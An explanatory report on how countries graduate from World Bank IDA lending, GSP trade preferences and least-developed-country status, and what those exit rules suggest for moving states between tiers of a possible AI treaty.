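# Graduation from World Bank concessional lending, trade preferences and least-developed-country status, and what it teaches about exit from AI treaty tiers

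## What is graduation, and why compare it with AI treaty tiers?

In development policy, graduation is a country's formal loss of a special status because it has passed a test of income or development. Such statuses let poorer countries receive cheaper loans, lower tariffs and longer deadlines for following trade rules from international bodies and richer governments. Three of these arrangements have run for more than half a century: the lending of the World Bank's International Development Association (IDA), the tariff cuts of the Generalized System of Preferences (GSP), and the United Nations list of least developed countries (LDCs).

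An international agreement on artificial intelligence that sorted states into tiers would need similar procedures. An AI treaty tier is a class of states with its own rights and duties under such an agreement, whether in force or proposed. A state that acquires better technology or safeguards may no longer belong in its original tier, and somebody then has to decide whether it moves.

### The three regimes

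IDA, founded in 1960, gives grants and cheap loans to poor countries, while the Bank's original lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), lends to creditworthy countries on terms closer to the market's. In the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, IDA committed $30.53 billion, including $8.45 billion in grants, according to the World Bank's *IDA Financing*. IDA serves 78 countries, and 35 countries no longer borrow from it, including China, India, South Korea and Vietnam, according to the World Bank's *What is IDA*. The argument for making countries leave is that IDA's money is limited. IDA's founding articles bar it from helping a country that could borrow on reasonable terms from private lenders or the IBRD, and the World Bank's *IDA20 Mid-Term Review* (2023) says graduation is meant to free up money from relatively richer borrowers for poorer ones.

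Under the GSP, rich importers charge developing countries lower tariffs without asking for equal concessions in return. Members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO), made this legally possible in June 1971, when they voted 48 to none to suspend for ten years their rule against favouring some trading partners over others. GATT's decision, *Generalized System of Preferences* (1971), lists three aims for developing countries: higher export earnings, industrialization and faster growth. It also notes a reservation by the rich countries, which described the preferences as temporary and not binding. The 1979 Enabling Clause made the legal permission permanent, but each importer still chooses whether to offer preferences and on what terms.

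That is why no single GSP exists. Murray (1995), in *Criteria for Graduation under the Generalized System of Preferences (GSP)*, a study for the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, traces the variety to importers' differing worries about which of their own industries would suffer. The European Union's version has three levels, according to the European Commission's *Generalised Scheme of Preferences*. Low- and lower-middle-income countries get partial or full tariff relief on two-thirds of product categories. Vulnerable countries that implement a list of conventions on rights, the environment and good governance pay no tariffs on the same categories. LDCs pay no tariffs on any product except arms and ammunition. New EU rules, signed in June 2026, apply for ten years from January 2027.

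The UN General Assembly created the least developed country (LDC) category in 1971, with 25 countries on the first list. The UN Committee for Development Policy's *Handbook on the Least Developed Country Category* (2024) defines LDCs as countries with low incomes and severe structural obstacles to sustainable development. It reports that by 2023 another 28 countries had joined the list and seven had graduated. The 45 countries on the list in May 2024 had 15 per cent of the world's people and 1.4 per cent of its output. The Committee (CDP), a body of 24 experts, reviews the list every three years and recommends changes, and the General Assembly decides whether to adopt them.

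Much of what an LDC receives comes from outside the UN. Importing countries open their markets, donor governments commit aid, and WTO agreements allow LDCs extra flexibility. The UN system caps or discounts LDCs' budget contributions and helps with delegates' travel. LDC status qualifies a country for these benefits, but each provider decides, within some agreed limits, how long to continue them after the country graduates.

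### The basic terms

All three regimes rely on gross national income (GNI) per capita, but their thresholds differ, so a country can be above the income line in two of them and far below it in the third. A country with a gross national income of $20 billion and ten million people has a GNI per capita of $2,000. That is above IDA's operational cutoff, the level above which the World Bank expects a country to start leaving, which has been $1,365 since July 2026. It is also above the $1,306 that the CDP used as its ordinary income line in 2024. But it is far below the upper-middle-income class, at which the EU removes countries from its GSP. That class began at $4,496 in the World Bank's classification for the year to June 2026.

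Income per head is a convenient measure, but the World Bank concedes that it does not fully capture a country's level of development. The Bank still defends it as a coherent indicator of relative poverty. Murray objected more strongly to schemes that relied on income alone, because some developing countries with high incomes had little industry or depended on a narrow range of exports. The LDC test combines income with measures of health, education and vulnerability to shocks.

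A concessional loan is a loan on easier terms than the market offers. The World Bank's *IDA Financial Products* sets out the terms in force from July 2026. A regular IDA credit runs for 31 years. The borrower pays no interest, and repays no principal for the first six years. It does pay a service charge on the outstanding balance, which for dollar credits was 1.29 per cent a year in the quarter beginning July 2026.

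The ordinary tariff in world trade is misleadingly called the most-favoured-nation (MFN) rate. A WTO member must generally give every other member the rate it gives its most favoured partner, so a member that charges 10 per cent on shoes from Brazil must also charge 10 per cent on shoes from Japan. Preference schemes and free trade agreements are exceptions to this rule.

The preference margin is the gap between the ordinary tariff rate and the lower preferential one. If shoes from a GSP country enter at 4 per cent when the ordinary rate is 10, the margin is six percentage points. Margins have often been much smaller on the goods that mattered to exporters. Hoekman, Mavroidis and colleagues, in *LDCs and the multilateral trading system*, report a calculation for the old European Economic Community scheme, which cut tariffs by roughly 100 per cent on "non-sensitive" goods but only about 15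 per cent on "very sensitive" ones. A 15 per cent cut to a 10 per cent tariff leaves a rate of 8.5 per cent and a margin of 1.5 points. Most developing countries' export interests lay in the very sensitive group. An exporter's loss from graduation therefore depends on the margin it was actually using.

A cliff effect is a large loss of benefits caused by a small move across a threshold. If a tariff scheme cut off every country on the day its income per person reached $4,500, a country at $4,510 would have lost all the preferences that a country at $4,490 still had. The three regimes usually delay the loss for some years after a country crosses the threshold, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove the threshold.

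### Exit on merit

Merit-based exit means that a state leaves a class because it has passed a published test. The United States has withdrawn trade preferences both with and without such a test. After 1986, as Murray recounts, it removed any country whose gross national product per head exceeded a calculated limit, which had reached $11,400 by the time of his study. Bahrain, Bermuda, Brunei and Nauru lost their preferences this way. In 1989 the president removed Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan by using a discretionary power over the list of eligible countries. An income test might eventually have removed some of the four, but the president chose to remove them, and no published figure determined when.

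A country can also lose trade preferences without graduating, either because the scheme expires or as a penalty. The African Growth and Opportunity Act, an American scheme for sub-Saharan Africa, expired in September 2025, according to UNCTAD's *Trade Preferences Outlook 2025* (2026), regardless of whether any beneficiary had become richer. In February 2020, the European Commission decided to withdraw part of Cambodia's preferences because of serious and systematic human rights violations, not because Cambodia no longer needed them.

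Trade law tends to favour graduation on merit. According to Trade Knowledge Exchange's *Generalised System of Preferences*, importers may exclude developing countries from a scheme or give them smaller benefits if they use objective criteria that reflect the level of development. Murray similarly distinguished graduation, which should depend on evidence that a country can compete without help, from safeguards, which respond to injury in the importer's own industry. The distinction is less clear in practice, because an objective test can also serve the importer's interests. The European Commission, for example, lists the removal of upper-middle-income countries among the ways its scheme protects the interests of European industry.

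Passing a test does not always settle whether or when a country graduates either, because people still have to make that decision. The World Bank says it has no mechanical formula for the timetable of an IDA graduation, and the UN Committee for Development Policy can decline to recommend a country that meets its criteria if it doubts that the progress will last. "Merit-based" is best read as a matter of degree, depending on how much of the outcome a government could have predicted from the rules.

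### Why designers of AI agreements look at these rules

States differ greatly in their capacity to build advanced AI and to supervise the companies that build it. Identical treaty duties would be too demanding for some states or too light for others, which is the usual argument for tiers. The hard part is persuading a government to accept the less favourable tier, and that government will probably ask first how long the arrangement lasts.

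Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, only a state that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state. Nothing a country has done since then can bring it into that class, and states outside it have complained about the inequality for decades. This restriction served the treaty's purpose of keeping the number of nuclear powers small, but it also made the division between the two groups permanent.

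An agreement with two classes of states is easier to defend if states can move between them. A minister who joins in the lower tier can tell parliament what the country has to do to leave it. States in the upper tier can say that the difference in treatment follows from a condition, such as weak security at data centres, and will end when the condition does. These arguments work only if a determined state could pass the test. If those who set the threshold can raise it whenever a state gets close, the division is as permanent as one based on a fixed date. Development graduation is an obvious place to look for experience, because governments there have had to set thresholds, measure countries against them and deal with the results.

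### Exit from benefits and exit from restrictions

A country that graduates from any of the three development regimes loses something it was receiving, which is the central complication in the comparison. This is exit from benefits, meaning a change of tier that takes away help or lighter obligations. The definition includes lighter obligations because they are worth money and time. For example, Murray notes that WTO rules on investment measures gave developed countries two years to remove measures that broke the rules, developing countries five and LDCs seven.

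In 2024 Bangladesh sent 47 per cent of its exports to the European Union, according to UNCTAD, and as an LDC it could send almost anything there duty-free. Its exporters therefore have a reason to want graduation later, while competing producers in Europe and rival exporters elsewhere who already pay the tariff have a reason to want it sooner. When a country leaves IDA, the donors and the poorer borrowers who share the same pool of money gain.

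A government may want the recognition that comes with graduation and still fear losing the benefits. Laos has treated leaving the LDC list as a national priority since 2000, and Bangladesh's government has presented graduation as a springboard to higher-income status, according to the UN Committee for Development Policy. Ghana, Papua New Guinea and Zimbabwe all met the criteria for joining the list at some point but refused, Zimbabwe at five separate reviews.

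Exit from restrictions is a change of tier that lifts limits on a state. Suppose an AI agreement caps the computing power that lower-tier states may use to train a single model, but lifts the cap for any state whose data centres and regulators pass an inspection. A lower-tier state with an ambitious AI industry would want to be inspected as soon as possible. States already free of the cap would resist, because they would lose part of their lead and because one more government's accidents or misuse could reach them. Their resistance would come partly from self-interest and partly from honest worry about safety, and an outsider might struggle to tell the two apart.

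When a country graduates from aid or trade preferences, the states that were paying for its treatment save money or recover tariff revenue, and may gain a partner. Murray even argued that a country which graduates fully should start giving preferences itself. By contrast, a state that graduates from an AI restriction becomes a competitor to the states above it.

A single tier could also combine support with restrictions. A lower-tier state might receive subsidised computing time and technical advice while it remains under the cap on training. Passing the test would end the subsidy and lift the cap, so its government would want to pass only if it valued the freedom to train larger models more than the support. A country with no prospect of training a large model might prefer to keep the help.

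## How does a country leave IDA?

A country leaves IDA in stages, based on its income and creditworthiness. The process starts when its GNI per capita rises above the operational cutoff. The World Bank then considers whether the country is creditworthy, which it defines as able to service new foreign debt at market interest rates over the longer term. A country that is above the cutoff but not creditworthy remains eligible for IDA, because otherwise it could borrow from neither IDA nor the IBRD.

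### The ladder from IDA to the IBRD

A country in the lowest category, IDA-only, has an income below the cutoff, and the Bank does not consider it creditworthy for IBRD loans. If its income stays above the cutoff for more than two years but its credit remains too weak, the Bank reclassifies it as a gap country. Because of the wait, one good year, caused for example by a spike in the price of an export crop, doesn't change a country's class. A gap country still borrows almost entirely from IDA, usually on somewhat harder terms.

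A positive creditworthiness assessment by the IBRD turns an IDA-only or gap country into a blend country, which may borrow from both institutions. The assessment has eight components:

- political risk
- what the country owes abroad, and whether it has the cash to pay
- the government's budget policy and its own debts
- the danger of running short of foreign currency
- the make-up of the economy and how fast it is likely to grow
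- how the authorities manage interest rates and the currency
- weaknesses in banks and other financial firms
- the debts of companies

The Bank does not publish how it judges these components, as Mathiasen, Landers and Martinez (2026) point out in *A Better Outcome for the Poorest*, a paper for the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank.

A government must request the assessment, and it has no deadline. It usually loses little at first by moving to blend status, because gap and blend countries generally get the same IDA terms and a blend country can also borrow from the IBRD. But the move brings graduation closer, so a government that prefers IDA's loans has a reason to delay its request. If an AI agreement used the same rule and passing an inspection lifted a cap on training, states would tend to apply too early, and inspectors would have to deal with states that weren't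 ready.

Graduation proper is the move from blend to IBRD-only status. IDA's deputies, who represent donor governments and other members, decide case by case whether a country graduates. They consider its economic prospects, its risk of being unable to pay its debts, its exposure to shocks, its institutions, and its poverty and social indicators. Graduation usually takes effect at the end of a replenishment, the period of about three years for which donors fund IDA. Past graduates spent roughly two replenishments as blend countries.

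Some countries have moved faster. A country with strong exports, large reserves and a good credit rating can graduate before its income even reaches the cutoff. Equatorial Guinea left in fiscal 1999, after oil discoveries raised both its income and its capacity to repay. (The Bank's fiscal years run from July to June and take the number of the year in which they end.)

### Countries above the line

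The number of countries eligible for IDA rose from 70 in 2020 to 78 in 2026, partly because IDA admitted more small states and Sri Lanka returned after its 2022 crisis. The Center for Global Development's *What Should Happen to IDA after It Loses Most of Its Clients?* (2011) had forecast that more than half of the eligible countries would leave within 10 to 15 years, and India and others did leave.

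Many countries have passed the income cutoff but stayed in IDA. Mathiasen and colleagues count 47 of the 78 IDA countries above the fiscal 2026 cutoff of $1,325. Ten of the 13 gap countries have been above that level since before 2020. The table gives some examples.

| Country | GNI per capita | Last year below $1,325 | Class in fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guyana | $20,140 | 2005 | Small economy |
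| St Lucia | $12,640 | Never | Blend, small economy |
| Kosovo | $6,910 | Never | Gap |
| Honduras | $3,020 | 2005 | Gap |
| Uzbekistan | $3,020 | 2009 | Blend |
| Papua New Guinea | $2,900 | 2007 | Blend |
| Bangladesh | $2,820 | 2015 | Gap |
| Pakistan | $1,430 | 2015 | Blend |
| Benin | $1,430 | 2021 | Gap |

The dates in the table are based on comparing past incomes with the 2026 cutoff. Earlier cutoffs were lower ($885 in fiscal 2003, for example), so Honduras probably exceeded the applicable cutoff before 2005. If anything, the table understates how long these countries have been above the cutoff.

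Guyana is the extreme case. Oil had raised its GNI per capita to $15,050 by 2022, more than eleven times the cutoff, and in fiscal 2024 it became the first high-income country in IDA. Fewer than 3 per cent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day. The World Bank still classed it as a gap country because the Bank had not yet assessed its creditworthiness. In late 2023 the Bank's management proposed to do so if Guyana's government asked, and to consider graduation at the end of IDA21, the replenishment that runs to June 2028. Management wanted a transition period because the world economy was weak. Donor and borrower representatives agreed to this plan in December 2023, according to the World Bank's *IDA20 Mid-Term Review and Launch of the IDA21 Replenishment Meetings*. They also agreed that no country should graduate when IDA20 ended in June 2025. If Guyana leaves in 2028, it will have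 been eligible to borrow from IDA for about five years as a high-income country.

Blend status has often lasted much longer than the two replenishments that past graduates needed. Mathiasen and colleagues read the Bank's strategies for all current blend countries and found that only Pakistan's mentioned graduation from IDA. In that strategy, the Bank predicted that Pakistan would not graduate before the strategy expires in fiscal 2035. The researchers estimate that Pakistan will have been a blend country for 20 years by then, but a World Bank table lists it as one since before fiscal 2000, which would make it at least 35. Blend countries also do not shift much of their borrowing to the IBRD while they wait. Excluding small economies, blend countries received an average of $7.5 billion a year from IDA between fiscal 2020 and 2025, and only $1.7 billion from the IBRD.

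### The exception for small economies

Some of the richest countries in IDA qualify under a standing exception that the Bank's board created in 1985 for small islands. These islands have tiny home markets, expensive infrastructure and few exports, and they are far from their customers. The first six were Dominica, Grenada, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia, St Vincent and the Grenadines, and Tonga. Most of them were not creditworthy at the time, so under the ordinary rules they could not have borrowed from any part of the World Bank. Another twelve islands joined over the following decades. Of these islands, only St Kitts and Nevis has graduated, in 1994.

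The islands that stayed have become much richer. The 17 that remained in 2023 had incomes averaging 74 per cent above the cutoff at the time the Bank admitted them. By fiscal 2024 the average was 345 per cent above the cutoff.

Many of them are now near or above a second, higher income threshold, the Graduation Discussion Income ($7,855 in fiscal 2026), at which the Bank starts discussing whether a country should also stop borrowing from the IBRD. Like IDA's cutoff, it triggers a review but does not decide the outcome. Mathiasen and colleagues list eight small economies above it, all of which can still use IDA: Guyana, St Lucia, St Vincent and the Grenadines, the Maldives, Grenada, Dominica, Tuvalu and the Marshall Islands.

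Since 2019, a small island that borrows only from the IBRD has been able to apply for IDA money. Its income must be no higher than the discussion level, it must be highly vulnerable to natural disasters or climate change, and it must have limited access to both commercial credit and IBRD loans. Fiji entered this way. St Lucia, with a GNI per capita of $12,640, would be too rich to enter under these rules, but it faces no equivalent income limit for staying.

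At the December 2023 meeting, members extended the exception to mainland states with no more than 1.5 million people, and Belize, Eswatini and Suriname have since gained access. Management had also proposed harder loan terms for small states whose incomes stayed above the discussion level for two years. Some representatives objected that these countries' exposure to climate disasters put them at high risk of debt distress, and the World Bank left the terms unchanged pending further talks.

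### How the cutoff lost its meaning

The Bank raises the cutoff every year for inflation, but not for real growth in the world economy. The cutoff equalled 17.4 per cent of the world's average GNI per capita in fiscal 1989, when the Bank introduced it, but only 10.3 per cent by fiscal 2024. The World Bank calculates that the fiscal 2024 cutoff would have been $2,225 instead of $1,315 if it had stayed at 17.4 per cent.

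Kenya's GNI per capita in 2022 was $2,170, about 65 per cent above the cutoff. But that was about 17 per cent of the world average, a share that would have put Kenya just under the cutoff in 1989. On the Bank's figures for 2022, six of the seven larger blend countries with active lending programmes were above the actual cutoff but below $2,225, the equivalent of the 1989 cutoff: Cameroon, the Republic of Congo, Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uzbekistan. The seventh, Papua New Guinea, was above both.

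A strict income rule would therefore have removed countries that were as poor, relative to the rest of the world, as those the cutoff originally let in. The Bank could have raised the cutoff, but its past reviews advised against this on the grounds that it would make little difference to the demand for IDA's money and might harm IDA's finances. The Bank kept the cutoff and applied it more loosely. It says the cutoff's erosion is why its approach to graduation has become more flexible and gradual over the past 30 years.

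As a result, a government can use the published figure to see when its transition begins, but the figure gives it very little information about when the transition will end. At the December 2023 meeting, some representatives asked whether the cutoff needed more thought, given that 60 per cent of IDA countries were above it. An AI agreement that sets a tier boundary at a fixed amount of computing power could have the same problem if the boundary isn't updated as the technology advances. Officials would then have to choose between enforcing an outdated boundary and making exceptions.

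### What predicts graduation

Researchers have used statistical models to test whether the Bank uses its discretion arbitrarily when countries graduate from IDA and the IBRD. If it did, a country's characteristics would be a poor guide to whether it had graduated.

In *Moving Up the Ladder*, a World Bank working paper, Dobronogov, Knack and Wilson (2020) used data on eligible countries from 1987 to 2016 to estimate how a country's characteristics were related to its probability of being an IDA graduate in fiscal 1989 to 2018. Throughout the period, richer, more creditworthy and larger countries were more likely to have graduated. From fiscal 1999 onwards, longer life expectancy, lower poverty, more urbanization and stronger institutions also predicted graduation. The paper links this change to the Bank's decision to weigh a broader set of factors after several countries had returned to IDA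 in the 1990s. The Bank's discretion therefore grew partly because some earlier graduations had not lasted and partly because the cutoff was falling.

The Bank uses a similar model for its own planning. In 2023 it projected that countries with 9.5 per cent of the IDA countries' population at the time would probably graduate by 2034. It expected population growth in the remaining countries to more than offset the loss.

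In *Crossing the Threshold*, another World Bank working paper, Heckelman, Knack and Rogers (2011) studied graduation from the IBRD between 1982 and 2008. They looked only at countries above the IBRD's income threshold and counted each country in each year as one observation. Their larger sample had 906 observations from 55 countries. A smaller sample, with up to 437 observations, left out 21 rich countries that had never borrowed or had stopped borrowing before the Bank had a graduation policy.

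Among countries that had passed the threshold, a one-standard-deviation rise in log income still raised the probability of being a graduate by about four percentage points. Better government institutions and greater political freedom each added about two. A recent banking crisis and a population below 1.5 million each lowered it by a little over one point. Surprisingly, countries that relied on a narrow range of exports were more likely to have graduated. Heckelman and colleagues suggest that many of these were oil exporters, and that there was little enthusiasm for lending to countries with windfall revenues.

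In the smaller sample, the model classified 87.2 per cent of observations correctly, compared with 65 per cent for the assumption that every country above the income threshold had graduated. With the rich countries included, the figures were 93.7 and 83 per cent. These results are a little less impressive than they look, because a country's status rarely changes from one year to the next. Only 14 countries with usable data graduated or went back to borrowing during the period, so most of the correct classifications were of countries whose status didn't change. The errors are informative because they include Hungary and Latvia, which graduated in 2007, when the model gave them probabilities of 45 and 22 per cent, and were both borrowing again by 2009.

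Heckelman and colleagues also looked for political favouritism. Other research had found that temporary members of the UN Security Council receive more World Bank projects, but membership did not help explain which countries had graduated. They found that a country with the same characteristics was less likely to be a graduate in the 2000s than in the 1980s. The IBRD's threshold had also been falling relative to world income, which might have made the Bank more lenient. But the two trends moved so closely together that the data could not show whether the falling threshold was the cause.

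The two studies suggest that the Bank's decisions follow a pattern broadly in line with its stated policy. This partly answers the charge that the decisions are arbitrary, but World Bank researchers helped write both studies, and a pattern found in decades of data doesn't much help a finance minister who wants to know whether the country will still have IDA loans in six years. The pattern can also change. In 2011, Heckelman and colleagues could still describe IDA eligibility as ending, with a few exceptions, once a country crossed the cutoff.

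### The dispute over rules and discretion

Mathiasen and colleagues call IDA's graduation policy lax. They object that the Bank uses two criteria, income and creditworthiness, to decide which countries are eligible, but many more to decide which must leave. The Bank can therefore cite climate risk or weak institutions to keep a country that is creditworthy and above the income cutoff. They also object that the move from gap to blend status depends on the borrower's initiative.

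Their third complaint is that the IBRD is too cautious in judging creditworthiness. Benin has issued five international bonds since 2020 and Honduras two, yet the Bank classes both as not creditworthy. They concede that selling bonds is a crude measure, and their list of issuers includes Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka, which have very low credit ratings. The repayment record they cite is better evidence. Over four decades of lending by development banks, the average default rate was 0.77 per cent, and the banks recovered about 95 per cent of what defaulting borrowers owed.

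Mathiasen and colleagues argue that this matters because IDA's money is scarce. Gap and blend countries took 42 per cent of it between fiscal 2020 and 2025, and IDA-only countries took 54 per cent. Stricter rules would free less than that 42 per cent for the poorest countries, because blend countries also supply about a third of the loan repayments that IDA recycles into new lending. Mathiasen and colleagues acknowledge that this income would shrink if those countries moved to the IBRD, and estimate that the loss would begin to affect IDA after two replenishments.

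The World Bank replies that a country can remain fragile long after its income passes the threshold. Of the 46 countries that had graduated from IDA by 2023, 13 had since returned. The Bank's review that year found little sign that the current blend countries were ready to leave. Of the ten whose debts it rated under its framework for low-income countries, three were in debt distress, four were at high risk of it and only Uzbekistan was at low risk. In the Republic of Congo, more than half the population lived on less than $2.15 a day. In Cabo Verde, which depends on tourism, GNI per capita fell 19 per cent in 2020.

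Nigeria's experience has since strengthened the Bank's argument. Its GNI per capita was $2,140 in 2022, well above the cutoff, but 2025 figures put it below the new cutoff of $1,365. An automatic income rule applied in 2022 would have removed Nigeria from IDA three years before it met the income test again.

Uzbekistan's place in IDA is harder for the Bank to justify. The country has a low risk of debt distress, sells bonds abroad, and has been a blend country since fiscal 2002. The Bank kept it in IDA in 2023, citing institutional weaknesses, a poverty rate of 25 per cent and the cost of completing its move to a market economy. Mathiasen and colleagues answer that many middle-income countries have large numbers of poor people, and that nothing about Uzbekistan's transition requires cheap loans at this stage. On these facts their argument is stronger, because if a country with sound credit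 can stay while it still has poor people and unfinished reforms, it is hard to see what would ever oblige it to leave.

They offer a rule of their own, as one possible scenario. A country would have to satisfy three conditions:

- its income has been at least double the cutoff for two replenishments
- its risk of debt distress is low or moderate
- it has access to capital markets, as the International Monetary Fund defines it

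Only Kosovo and Uzbekistan meet all three conditions. They would graduate to the IBRD's ordinary terms, as would Guyana under a separate provision for high-income countries. Thirteen others that meet two conditions, including Bangladesh, Benin and Honduras, would move to the IBRD with the help of a new, cheaper kind of loan. St Lucia, the Maldives and Grenada would stay with IDA despite incomes above $10,000. So even this rule would leave most of the 47 countries above the cutoff in IDA, and the mix of loans for the thirteen would still be decided case by case. The rule would set conditions that a government could check for itself, replacing the present open-ended list of reasons for staying in IDA.

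In *Improve IDA Impact*, also for the Center for Global Development, Kenny (2026) complained in November of "considerable slippage" in graduating countries above the threshold, and urged IDA to follow its rules more strictly in the next replenishment. Yet the present policy allows a country to remain in IDA for twenty years while above the cutoff, so stricter adherence would achieve little unless members also changed the policy. They can discuss changing it at the mid-term review of IDA21, due at the end of 2026, before they negotiate the next replenishment in 2027.

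## How does a country or a product lose GSP tariff preferences?

Each importer writes its own GSP scheme, so a country can lose its preferences in one market and keep them in another. It can also lose them for a single product while its other exports still enter at the lower rate. Some exits depend on income or export success, but importers also withdraw preferences as punishment, and a whole scheme can expire. The American and European schemes provide examples of each.

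### Countries under American law

The U.S. Code's *Designation of beneficiary developing countries* requires the president to end a country's preferences after determining that the World Bank classes it as high-income. The high-income threshold was $13,936 per person in the Bank's classification for the year to June 2026, about three times the level at which the EU withdraws its preferences. A country with an income of $8,000 per person would therefore exceed the EU's limit but not the American one.

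The president may also withdraw, suspend or limit any country's preferences well before that point. The law lists factors to consider but attaches no numbers or weights to them. Some concern development, such as income per person and living standards. Others concern workers' rights or the country's treatment of American business, including access to its markets, protection of patents and copyrights, and barriers to investment and services. In 1989 the president used this kind of discretion to remove Hong Kong and three other Asian economies. Because the list covers both development and American commercial interests, a president can use the same power to graduate a successful country or to pressure an uncooperative one.

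The law requires withdrawal for some kinds of government conduct, including seizing American property without compensation, ignoring arbitration awards won by Americans, sheltering terrorists, and failing to take steps to protect workers' rights. But the president can overlook any of these by finding that keeping the country in the scheme serves the national economic interest, so there is still a good deal of choice.

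### American limits on single products

The competitive need limits end a country's GSP preference for a single product. Under the U.S. Code, a country reaches a limit if in one calendar year it supplies at least half of all American imports of a product, or ships more than a set dollar amount of it. The president must then end duty-free treatment for that product from that country by 1 November of the following year.

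The dollar limit was $75 million in 1996 and rises by $5 million a year, reaching $195 million for 2020 and $225 million for 2026. A country that shipped $196 million of an article in 2020 would have lost duty-free treatment on all of it, not just the $1 million above the limit. The limit has also become tighter over time because the annual increase is fixed in dollars. The increase was 6.7 per cent in 1997 but only 2.6 per cent in 2020, so a product whose exports grew by a steady 5 per cent a year would have moved closer to the limit. IDA's income cutoff has tightened in a similar way.

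The limits do not apply to least developed or sub-Saharan African beneficiaries. The 50 per cent test does not apply if nobody in the United States has made a competing product in the previous three years, and the president may waive it when total American imports of the product are small. The president may also waive both limits after asking the US International Trade Commission whether American producers would be harmed. In deciding, the president must give great weight to the country's openness to American goods and its protection of intellectual property.

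These exceptions make it hard to treat the limits as a pure test of competitiveness. A country can dominate the American market for a product and keep its preference because no American firm makes anything similar, while a country that sells much less may lose its preference because it competes with a domestic industry. The president may restore a lost preference if the country's exports fall back below the limits.

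### The lapse of the American programme

These American rules have had no practical effect since the programme's legal authority expired at the end of 2020. According to *GSP Expiration* (2021), a guide from the Office of the US Trade Representative, goods that had entered duty-free under the GSP became subject to ordinary tariffs, and only Congress could renew the programme.

Congress has not renewed the GSP, which by December 2026 had been out of force for almost six years. In September 2026, Congress extended two other preference programmes, the African Growth and Opportunity Act and a scheme for Haiti (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). They now expire at the end of 2028, according to Law360's *US Extends Trade Programs With African Countries, Haiti*.

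Earlier lapses were shorter. The notes to the U.S. Code record at least nine between 1993 and 2018, the longest lasting about two years. Each time, Congress later let importers claim refunds of the duties they had paid, usually within 180 days of the renewal. Importers might therefore have expected the same after 2020, especially as the House of Representatives had passed the 2018 renewal by 400 votes to 2. Lincicome (2024) cited that margin in Senate testimony, *Revitalizing and Renewing GSP, AGOA and Other Trade Preference Programs*. This time, members of Congress could not agree on whether, or how far, to reform the programme, according to *Support for GSP Highlighted in Hearing but Prospects for Renewal Still Uncertain*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. All 119 developing countries in the programme lost its benefits, however poor they were. An AI agreement with careful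 rules for moving between tiers could still face the same problem if a tier's benefits depended on one country's legislature renewing them.

### The European income test

The EU's current GSP law, Regulation 978/2012, applies until the end of 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1395 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) will replace it and apply from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2036, except that duty-free access for LDCs has no end date. The Parliament approved the new regulation on 28 April 2026 and the Council, which represents the member states, approved it on 22 May.

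Both laws use the same income test. A country loses the standard GSP, the lowest of the EU's three levels, once the World Bank has classed it as upper-middle-income or high-income for three consecutive years, so one unusually good year is not enough, as with IDA's waiting period. LDCs are exempt from the test, so Tuvalu keeps its duty-free access although its income is well above the threshold. A country also leaves the standard GSP if it has a trade agreement with the EU that gives it equal or better access for substantially all its trade.

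In the preamble to its new regulation, the European Union gives two reasons for the income test. Richer countries can diversify their exports without preferences, and keeping them in the scheme would put their goods in competition with those of poorer countries. The EU also calls for removing countries that have moved from central planning to markets and become "powerful economies" with a strong position in trade. It names no such country and gives no figure for what counts as one, so even the EU's scheme does not rely entirely on numerical tests.

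It was once much harder for a country to lose its preferences under the EU's income test. *The impact of the EU Generalized System of Preferences on Exports* (Cuyvers and Soeng, 2010) describes the version in force from 2006, which removed a country only if it had been high-income for three years and its five largest groups of exports under the GSP made up less than 75 per cent of the total. A rich country that depended on a few products could therefore keep its preferences.

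Cuyvers and Soeng also tested whether graduation was working, using 1994 to 2007 data on GSP exports and the use of available preferences by South-East Asian countries, China and Latin America. They concluded that graduation based on a country's level of development had been largely ineffective. Graduation based on market share appeared to work for industrial goods, but in textiles the countries with larger shares seemed to do better. The test is indirect because it relies on statistical links between income, market share and the use of preferences. Few of the countries were rich enough to meet the income rule anyway, a weakness the EU later dealt with by lowering the income threshold. China, Thailand, Ecuador and the Maldives all left the scheme at the start of 2015.

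### The European product limits

The EU also withdraws preferences for groups of products from countries that still pass the income test. It divides imports into sections, such as footwear, textiles or plastics, and calculates each country's share of the section's imports from all GSP beneficiaries, including LDCs. If a standard GSP country's average share over three years exceeds the limit, the country loses its preferences for the whole section. The European Commission reviews the list every three years and can suspend or restore preferences.

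The Council of the European Union's final text of the new regulation lowers most of the limits. The table compares the new limits with those in the current EU rules and the American rules.

| Rule | EU until end of 2026 | EU from 2027 | United States (lapsed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income class at which a country leaves | Upper-middle, for three years | Upper-middle, for three years | High |
| Main product limit | 57% of imports from GSP countries | 47% of imports from GSP countries | 50% of all imports, or a dollar amount |
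| Limit for textiles and clothing | 47.2% | 37% | Same as main limit |
| Limit for live plants, oils and fats, and minerals | 17.5% | 17.5% | Same as main limit |

The Commission proposed the lower limits to concentrate preferences on less competitive products and needier countries, according to *GSP Review* on GSP Hub, an information site about the EU scheme. EUbusiness reports that the change is also meant to create openings for other beneficiaries, particularly LDCs.

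The effect of a limit based on a share of GSP imports depends on which countries are in the scheme. The main limit was 17.5 per cent before China left. China's exit made total GSP imports much smaller, so every remaining country's share rose even if its exports did not grow. The Commission raised the limit to 57 per cent to compensate. Under the new regulation, the Commission can still adjust the limit when countries enter or leave because of the income test or a trade agreement.

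Product graduation does not apply to LDCs or to countries in GSP+, the middle level of the EU's scheme, because the EU says they export a narrow range of goods. LDCs can still lose preferences on rice, however. The new law sets a threshold for each country equal to its average shipments over ten years, which for Cambodia in 2027 is 216,047 tonnes. If imports from a country exceed its threshold by more than 45 per cent, which for Cambodia means a total above about 313,000 tonnes, the EU restores the ordinary tariff at once and limits preferential imports with a quota the following year. This is a safeguard rather than a form of graduation, since its stated purpose is to protect European rice producers.

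### An exporter that passes the limit while still poor

Suppose a country has an income of $2,500 per person, far below the upper-middle-income class. Over three years it sells the EU an average of €1 billion of footwear a year, while all GSP beneficiaries together sell €2 billion. Its share is 50 per cent, so it would keep its footwear preference under the current limit of 57 per cent but lose it under the new limit of 47 per cent.

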